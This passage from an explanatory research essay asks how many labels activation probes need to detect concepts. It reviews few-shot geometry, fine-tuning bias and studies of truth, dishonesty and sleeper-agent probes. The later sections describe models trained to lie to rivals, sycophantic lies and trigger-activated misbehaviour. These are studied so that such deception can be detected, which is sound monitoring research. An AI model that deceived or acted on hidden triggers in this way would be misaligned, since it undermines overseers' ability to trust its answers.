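A probe with an L1 penalty can still combine units after the rotation, so it doesn't necessarily fail, but Ng's bound no longer guarantees that it needs fewer labels than linear growth in d would require. The absolute weights of a vector of length one along the concept sum to 1 before the rotation and about 51 after it. The budget B must grow by the same factor, so B² grows by about 2,600, or 0.64 × 4,096. Since B² multiplies the logarithm in Ng's bound and is now proportional to d, the bound grows at least linearly with d.

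Axis alignment therefore saves labels only for a learner that favours few units. The saving can be enormous for such a learner, and the difference of means gets none of it. (The axes needn't be neurons. An L1 probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder would have the same advantage for concepts that line up with those features.)

The example puts the difference of means at a disadvantage because the other 4,095 units contain only noise. Donnelly and Roegiest found that other cells in the real network also carried sentiment, and a learner that uses every cell can combine those signals. The example also spreads noise evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. If the noise filled only 50 of them, including the one with the concept, the formula would apply with d = 50. Sixteen labels would then give 82%, and about 100 would give 90%, with or without a rotation.

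### What decides few-shot accuracy

So the number of units may matter much less than how activations vary. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) worked this out more generally in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*. They tested an image network with 2,048 units in its last feature layer on pairs drawn from 1,000 concepts it had not been trained on, such as coatis and numbats. For each pair, they averaged the activation vectors of a few images of each concept and assigned new images to the nearer average. This method is a rotation-invariant difference of means with the cut-off halfway between the two averages.

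The method averaged 98.6% accuracy with five images of each concept and 92.0% with one. Ten labels in 2,048 dimensions is far fewer than Ng's theorem requires in the worst case. The same method reached only about 50% to 65% on raw pixels or on an untrained network, so training had arranged the activations in a way that made the concepts easier to tell apart.

Sorscher and colleagues derived a formula for the error. For m examples of each concept, the chance of misclassifying a new example of concept a is 1 − Φ(SNR), where SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio:

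SNR = ½ × [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √(1/(Dm) + O_b/m + O_a)

R_a² is the average squared distance between examples of concept a and their centre, and R_b² is the same for concept b. The separation S is the squared distance between the two centres, divided by R_a². The learner needs fewer examples when the centres are farther apart relative to the spread around them.

D is the effective dimension of the variation within concept a. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along its principal axes, then

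D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If variance is equal in 50 directions and zero elsewhere, D = 50. If there are only two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, D = 100/82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variance is in one of them. In the trained image network, D was about 35.

O_a and O_b, the signal-noise overlaps, measure how much examples of each concept vary along the line between the two centres. O_a isn't divided by m, so it limits accuracy however many labels there are. In the 4,096-unit example, this limit comes from the noise on unit 1, which keeps the accuracy of the difference of means from exceeding 92.4%.

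The remaining term, R_b²/R_a² − 1, is a bias that appears when one concept is more varied than the other. The average of a few examples from a varied class tends to be far from the class's true centre, so new examples of that class are often nearer the other average. When separating two kinds of flower, the network classified 87% of prairie gentians correctly but only 44% of plumbagos. The bias could be a serious problem for concept detectors, which usually separate one concept from everything else. "Everything else" is extremely varied, so a detector built this way from a few labels would tend to produce false positives.

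### Is a high dimension good or bad?

Sorscher and colleagues conclude that a higher effective dimension makes few-shot learning easier. The formula's benefit from a larger D applies when the separation S stays the same. This is consistent with the made-up example, where 4,096 noisy dimensions were much worse than 50, because each extra dimension added its own noise, which increased the total spread and shrank S.

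Spreading the same total noise over 200 dimensions instead of 50 raises the accuracy with 16 labels from 82% to 96%. Part of the gain comes from less noise along the concept's direction. The rest arises because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the errors in the learner's weights rarely line up with the variation in a new example.

(The formula contains only the dominant terms. For the made-up example it gives d/2 where the earlier calculation has d, because it leaves out a term for noise directions that the two concepts share.)

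### No term depends on the axes

A rotation doesn't change any quantity in the formula, because each is a distance between points or a variance along some direction. Sorscher and colleagues tested something close to this by giving the learner either M of the network's units, chosen at random, or M random weighted combinations of all the units. The results in both cases fitted the same prediction, in which the signal-to-noise ratio is divided by √(1 + D/M). With D = 35 and M = 200, the ratio falls by about 8%.

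If a single unit had held each concept, a random tenth of the units would usually not have included that unit. So the network evidently didn't need a dedicated unit for each new concept to learn it from a few examples.

The main limitations are that these are image networks and that each test compares only two concepts. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* reports that the same kind of geometry determines the error of few-shot classifiers on human brain activity, but that evidence also comes from vision.

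In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for language models. They analysed logistic regression with an L2 penalty in an idealised setting where all p dimensions are equally noisy, and accuracy depends on the ratio of labels to dimensions, n/p. They then trained probes on different numbers of labels from three datasets, using two layers each of a Qwen and a Llama model. A predictor based on the theory followed the changes in accuracy with a median correlation of 0.90.

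That correlation is inflated because, for each of the 12 settings, they reported the penalty strength at which the predictor ranked the accuracies best. More importantly, p never changed within a setting, so the test can't separate the effect of n/p from the effect of n alone, or show whether the effective dimension would predict accuracy better than the number of coordinates.

Gao and colleagues also compared their tuned probe with a difference of means on six models and six datasets, using most of each dataset for training. At each method's best layer, the difference of means was about 4 points less accurate on average. We would expect this from the overlap term, because a difference of means ignores how activations vary around the averages, however many labels are used. With few labels, the disadvantage may disappear. In the image network, Sorscher and colleagues found that a classifier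 that maximises the margin between the classes did about as well as simple averages up to roughly eight examples per concept, and did better only with more examples.

The choice of learner therefore matters even among learners without an L1 penalty. Small preprocessing choices can matter too. Gao and colleagues use a rotation-invariant penalty, but they rescale every coordinate to the same variance before fitting, which makes the whole procedure depend on the choice of axes.

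### What does fine-tuning favour?

People often elicit a concept by fine-tuning the model, which means training its weights further on labelled examples. Many settings of the weights fit a small set of labels, and gradient descent tends to reach some of them rather than others. This bias acts like a penalty even when the training objective doesn't include one.

Two papers from 2026 derive that penalty for diagonal linear networks. In their simplest form, these are linear models in which the weight on each feature is a product of two trainable numbers, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. The gradient for uᵢ is vᵢ times the gradient for βᵢ, and the gradient for vᵢ is uᵢ times the gradient for βᵢ. A feature's weight therefore hardly changes at first if both factors are near zero, but changes quickly if they are large. Training from small weights favours solutions with few features, and training from pretrained weights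 favours the features already used in pretraining.

Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, start fine-tuning from the pretrained predictor itself. When the two factors of each weight start out almost equally large, the hidden penalty on βᵢ takes a simple form:

| Feature i in the pretrained predictor | Penalty |
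|---|---|
| Not used | the absolute value of βᵢ |
| Used, and βᵢ keeps its sign | 0 |
| Used, and βᵢ changes sign | twice the absolute value of βᵢ |

So fine-tuning behaves like an L1 penalty on new features and leaves familiar ones free. Suppose r features matter for the new task, and q of those are missing from the pretrained predictor or have the wrong sign in it. Suppose the predictor also uses f features that don't matter. Without noise in the labels, the number of examples that is enough to recover the right weights is proportional to

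r + f + q log d

With d = 4,096 and ten relevant features, none of them inherited, this comes to 10 + 10 × 8.3 = 93. If pretraining supplies nine of the ten with the right signs and nothing else, it is about 18. (Both numbers need multiplying by an unknown constant.)

A large f can eliminate the saving. A language model uses its features to predict all kinds of text, and most of them are irrelevant to any particular concept. If pretraining had used all 4,096 features, r + f would be 4,096, and the guarantee would be no better than for fitting every weight with no preference. The hidden penalty doesn't help the learner choose among familiar features, because it doesn't apply to them. Declèves and colleagues point out that an explicit L1 penalty can still help if it is weaker on familiar features but not zero. With noisy labels, the learner also has to stop early, and irrelevant features from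 pretraining may remain.

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, by Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), covers a different procedure that resets the output weights before fine-tuning so that the predictions start at zero. After this reset, only the sizes of the pretrained weights matter, not their signs. For a feature with weight z, the hidden penalty is about z²/(2√k) when k is large and roughly proportional to the absolute value of z when k is small. The number k depends on how large the weights were at the start and can also grow with the feature's pretrained weight.

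The same procedure can therefore act like an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty, or an L2 penalty that is weaker on pretrained features. But it can't combine the strongest preference for few features with the strongest preference for pretrained ones. Suppose the penalty scales with z to the power a and with the pretrained weight to the power b. Then a is 1 for L1 and 2 for L2, while b is −1 for the strongest preference for pretrained features and 0 for none. Anguita and colleagues prove that a + b is always at least 1, so a full L1-like preference for few features (a = 1) leaves no preference for pretrained ones (b = 0). Intermediate settings give some of each.

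They also trained a real image network on 98 classes and then fine-tuned it to distinguish two new ones. Making the earlier layers' starting weights smaller improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as the theory predicts, although the ordering of the settings wasn't always consistent. They didn't control how many features the new task needed or how many it shared with the old one, so the experiment supports the general theory more than the formula.

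Neither theory shows that fine-tuning a language model favours concepts on neurons. A diagonal network multiplies its weights feature by feature, so its design already treats the axes differently from other directions. Anguita and colleagues note that a linear network with full weight matrices and a single output has the same bias whatever the scale of its starting weights. They add that networks with ReLU neurons can favour sparse solutions, so a preference for few units is more plausible for MLP neurons than for the residual stream.

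In the residual stream, the earlier argument about gradient descent also applies to fine-tuning. Plain gradient descent may well favour directions that the pretrained weights already amplify, but nothing makes it favour the coordinate axes. Adam does treat the axes differently from other directions, and most fine-tuning uses Adam or a close relative. One could test whether this reduces the number of labels needed by fine-tuning a model and a copy with a rotated residual stream on the same handful of examples, once with each optimizer.

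## Which concepts can be drawn out of current models with few labels?

The number of labels a concept needs depends on how a particular model's activations vary, so researchers have to measure it for each concept and can't work it out from theory alone. For a topic such as environmental reporting, about a hundred labels are enough to train a good probe. Truth and honesty are harder because, although probes for them often score well, many turn out to track something else, including one trained on more than 100,000 examples.

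### A handful of positive examples

Someone who wants to detect rare misbehaviour by a model usually has many examples of normal behaviour but few of misbehaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether the normal examples can make up for the shortage. They trained several types of probe on two tasks, with 1 to 10 positive examples. One task was to recognise spam emails from the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9b. The other was to recognise dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, a benchmark in which a model is asked a neutral question and then pressured to give a different answer.

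The table shows how much the five best types of probe gained on average from using all available negative examples instead of only as many as there were positives. Recall is the share of positives a probe catches when its cut-off wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

| Test | Positive examples | Change in AUC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails (1,750 negatives) | 1 to 10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
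| Spam emails | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers (340 negatives) | 1 to 10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50 to 150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1 to 10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50 to 150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

A difference of means shows why extra negatives help and where the help stops. If activations have variance σ² along some direction, an average of five examples has an error variance of σ²/5. With five examples of each class, the difference between the two averages therefore has an error variance of 0.4σ². With 1,750 negatives it falls to about 0.2σ², the same as with ten examples of each class. More negatives can't lower it further, because the rest of the error comes from the five positives. (Other probes may gain more, since the negatives also show them how ordinary activations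 vary.)

The last two rows are less encouraging. Probes trained on many ordinary emails caught fewer spam text messages at the strict cut-off, perhaps because the extra emails made them more specific to email. And if only one answer in 10,000 were dishonest, even that cut-off would produce about 100 false alarms for each dishonest answer.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the positives this way raised AUC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the real examples. Adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse on average, probably because the generated emails were too alike. Larger Qwen models tended to need fewer positives, though the trend wasn't steady.

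These gains don't show whether spam or dishonesty takes fewer labels to detect, because the two tasks used different models and different numbers of negatives. Both tests also left out cases that were difficult for the model. The spam test kept only emails the model classified correctly when asked directly, and the MASK test kept only questions it answered correctly before the pressure. This filtering makes sense if the aim is to detect information the model already has, but it means the probes had to learn a distinction the model could already make, from labels that mostly matched its own answers.

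### A hundred labels for a topic

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) shows in more detail how accuracy grows with the number of labels. Its probes were trained to recognise sentences about environmental, social and governance topics in company reports and news. Experts had labelled 2,000 sentences for each topic. The probe scores the activations in each layer separately and then combines the scores. The table gives the average accuracy for four models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Its last column is for a classifier that was trained on 1,600 labels and uses only counts of words and word pairs.

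| Topic | Always answering "no" | 100 labels | 250 labels | 1,000 labels | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 67.1% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Social | 59.8% | 86.5% | 88.4% | 90.2% | 86.5% |
| Governance | 73.1% | 81.3% | 84.0% | 86.8% | 85.6% |

Governance is harder than the other two topics, and the difference is clearest when accuracy is compared with always answering "no". For the other two topics, 100 labels bring the probe about 88% of the way from that baseline to its accuracy with 1,000 labels, but for governance only 60%. With 100 labels, the governance probe also does worse than word counts with 1,600 labels, while the environmental probe does better. The experts agreed least often about governance, so some of the difficulty may come from the concept's unclear boundaries.

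The probe had help beyond the 100 labels. The researchers put each sentence into a prompt that asked about the topic, often with a definition. They compared prompts using the labels of all 2,000 sentences, and used 500 of those labels to choose how to combine activations from different words. On governance, the accuracy of a probe that read only the last word's activations varied by 3 to 5 points across seven prompts, nearly as much as the 5.5 points gained by going from 100 labels to 1,000.

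In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) also found that prompting the model about the task before probing significantly improved accuracy on content moderation, question answering and sentiment. A plain-language definition tells the model which concept is wanted, and counting labels leaves out that information.

Asking the model directly, with no labels, gave 90.8% on environmental sentences, 81.8% on social ones and 80.5% on governance ones. The probe with 100 labels was barely better than this on environmental and governance sentences but clearly better on social ones, perhaps because the labels show which sentences the experts counted as social.

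### Do cleaner features save labels?

If sparse-autoencoder features correspond to concepts, L1 probes that use them should do best when labels are scarce, for the same reason as with neurons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2 to 1,024 training examples on 113 classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another.

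They first selected the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then trained an L1 probe on those. For a fair comparison, their baseline was whichever of five ordinary methods did best on validation data. They then added the sparse-autoencoder probe as a sixth option to choose from. On average, it brought no meaningful improvement at any number of examples, and it didn't help when one class was much rarer than the other.

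This is the most direct evidence on whether axis alignment saves labels in practice, and it is negative, at least for these features. It doesn't refute the theory, which predicts a saving only for concepts that sit on a few axes. The features may not match the tasks well enough, or the autoencoder may lose information that the original activations contain. One feature that seemed to detect the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it responded to the English words.

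### When two concepts agree on almost every example

A probe can reach high accuracy by learning a concept that correlates with the intended one. Suppose the two concepts agree on 90% of inputs. The chance that randomly chosen examples include no case where they disagree is 35% for ten examples (0.9¹⁰) and 0.5% for 50 (0.9⁵⁰). If the concepts agree on 99% of inputs, the chance for 50 examples is 61%, and it takes 299 examples to bring it below 5%.

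If the two concepts agree on every example in the sample, the labels can't distinguish them, and which one the probe learns depends on its inductive bias. Even one example where they disagree may not be enough, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit that example as an exception. If the probe learns the wrong concept, it will still get 90% on an ordinary test set, so it will appear to have learned the right one.

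If two concepts agree on every training example, more labels can't help tell them apart. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built such a case with a simple game. Each prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite answer, so the true bit and the required answer always match with an ally and always differ with a rival.

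Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave every rival in the test the false answer, and then trained a probe for the true bit on about 350 ally trials. On rival trials, that probe had an AUC of 0.006, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. The information was there all along. (The second probe also had twice as many examples, and it may simply read a copy of the bit, since the prompt states it.)

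In another experiment, only one of two probes for the same Llama model reversed on rival trials, with an AUC of 0.080 compared with 0.986 for the other. Both were perfect on new ally trials, so testing on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data didn't reveal the difference.

### Truth probes that track something else

Real truth probes fail in a similar way. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models. The models answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers then checked whether probes from earlier work scored the true answers above the false ones.

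They also built a test that separates truth from following instructions. One question asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The probe scores two answers, "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. The table gives AUC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. In the "same prompt" column, both the true and the false answer follow the instruction to play the character, so the probe can't use the prompt to tell which is true.

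| What the probe's training data contained | Each answer after its own prompt | Same prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, answered "yes" and "no" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| 129,776 truthful and dishonest answers | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

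The probe with by far the most training data did worst on the obedience test, slightly worse than a probe built from a single question. In most training data, a truthful answer is also an obedient one, so more of the same data doesn't separate the two. The last probe, which von Klinski and colleagues designed themselves, was trained on data that includes examples in which obeying means giving a false answer, so its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because none of them appeared in its training data.

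Other correlated concepts may remain untested. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for correlated concepts, but its AUC on the characters was 0.171 when both answers followed the same prompt.

The single-question method has worked better elsewhere. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* describes probes for models trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. Contrasting "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" gave a direction that detected the misbehaviour well. Anthropic attributes this to the prominence of the distinction in those models' activations, and leaves open whether it would be as prominent in a model that became deceptive without such training. Two labels can be enough when the intended concept dominates the difference between the examples, but the later tests show that the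 method can do very badly when it doesn't.

### One truth direction or many?

Truth probes also tend to fail on kinds of questions that were absent from their training data. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using seven sets of questions. Probes transferred between similar sets, such as two collections of trivia, but mostly failed between trivia, biology and mathematics. Most pairs of directions had a cosine below 0.5. When the researchers used an L1 penalty, the probes for most pairs of tasks shared fewer than 15% of their coordinates. That isn't what one would expect if a single neuron held "correctness". (L1 probes can choose rather arbitrarily among correlated coordinates, though, so the low overlap is weaker evidence than the failure to transfer.)

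Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They used statements whose truth depends on definitions, facts, logic, fiction or ethics, and found that a probe trained on any one of these types worked well on the others. But the probes had an AUC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. The probes did about as badly when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements went against what the user expected. A probe trained on all the types, including these two, did well on each.

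Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training a probe on one type often fails to find it. The failure to transfer doesn't rule out a general direction, but a probe can also succeed on every type by adding separate directions together. Suppose truth lies along the first coordinate for trivia and the second for mathematics, and the other coordinate is always zero in each case. The direction (1, 1) then works for both, although nothing in the model represents truth in general. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up their seven separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks, which fits this explanation.

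On either view, the labels need to cover the situations where the probe will be used. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on six tasks still performed substantially worse on the seventh. Training the language model further can also change how well a probe trained on labels from one situation works in another. In the larger Llama model that Ying and colleagues studied, probes for ordinary truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before the developers trained it as a chatbot and 0.62 afterwards.

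Some probes generalise well. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used artificial conversations to train probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm. The probes also worked well on varied real conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers probes that Google uses to detect misuse, reports that probes needed both a suitable design and varied training data to generalise broadly. The variety of the examples seems to matter at least as much as their number.

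### Weak labels are a different problem

Few-label experiments usually assume the labels are right. Weak labels, such as those from a smaller model, may be plentiful but often wrong, and their usefulness then depends on whether the errors follow a pattern.

Random labeling errors mostly increase the number of labels needed. If two classes are equally common and a fraction ε of the labels is flipped at random, the difference between the class averages is multiplied by 1 − 2ε but keeps its direction. The difference-of-means method then needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or about 2.8 times as many when 20% are wrong.

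Now suppose the supervisor labels examples using a different concept, one that agrees with the intended concept 90% of the time. The labels are still 90% accurate, but every error falls where the two concepts disagree. More labels make the learner better at copying the supervisor, including the supervisor's errors. As in Jayabahu's case, the labels match the wrong concept perfectly, so the learner can recover the intended concept only if something other than the labels favours it.

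In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned strong models on labels from much weaker ones. On language tasks, the strong models usually became more accurate than their supervisors. One explanation they explored is that the intended concept is already salient in the strong model, which makes it easier to learn than the supervisor's mistakes. The gains were much smaller when the models had to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. This is a reason for caution about concepts such as honesty and harmlessness, where a supervisor's errors are likely to be systematic. For example, a supervisor might reward answers that only sound honest.

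Kantamneni and colleagues tested both kinds of error. When they flipped labels at random, sparse-autoencoder probes did no better than ordinary ones. But they also found real errors in CoLA, a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. (People had disagreed with 13% in an earlier check.)

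The researchers trained several classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the votes. All were about equally accurate overall. But on the disputed sentences, a single sparse-autoencoder feature matched the votes more often than a probe on 128 features did, and that probe matched them considerably more often than ordinary logistic regression. This suggests that the more flexible classifiers had learned some of the labelling errors. A classifier limited to one feature can't fit those errors in the same way, which is a good reason to look for single units. But since the feature's overall accuracy was no higher, it must have done worse on the undisputed sentences. The votes may also sometimes be wrong.

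Another of their datasets, for telling ChatGPT's text from human text, unintentionally had more full stops at the end of the ChatGPT examples. One feature had an AUC of 0.82 on this task but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ordinary probe also responded most strongly to punctuation.

### What would support a claim that few labels are enough?

To show that a concept can be drawn out with few labels, a study should plot accuracy against the number of labels and report the spread over many random samples, because an unlucky sample can give lower accuracy than the average. The count should include any labels used to choose the layer, the prompt or the unit. The curve should also cover data from a different source, as when probes trained on emails were tested on text messages. The sentiment neuron's label curve for film reviews meets only some of these requirements.

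Researchers should also test the probe on examples where the intended concept disagrees with a control concept. The control should be a plausible alternative that usually agrees with the intended concept. For truth, it could be obedience or what the user believes. Finally, some training labels should contain the errors a real supervisor would make, because random label flips are much easier to overcome. None of the studies described here seems to combine all these checks.

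A probe may learn from ten labelled examples, but testing which of two concepts it learned can take more. Estimating its accuracy to within about 10 percentage points on inputs where the concepts disagree takes roughly 100 such inputs. If the concepts disagree on 10% of inputs, researchers would have to label about 1,000 random examples to find that many, or write 100 that separate the concepts.
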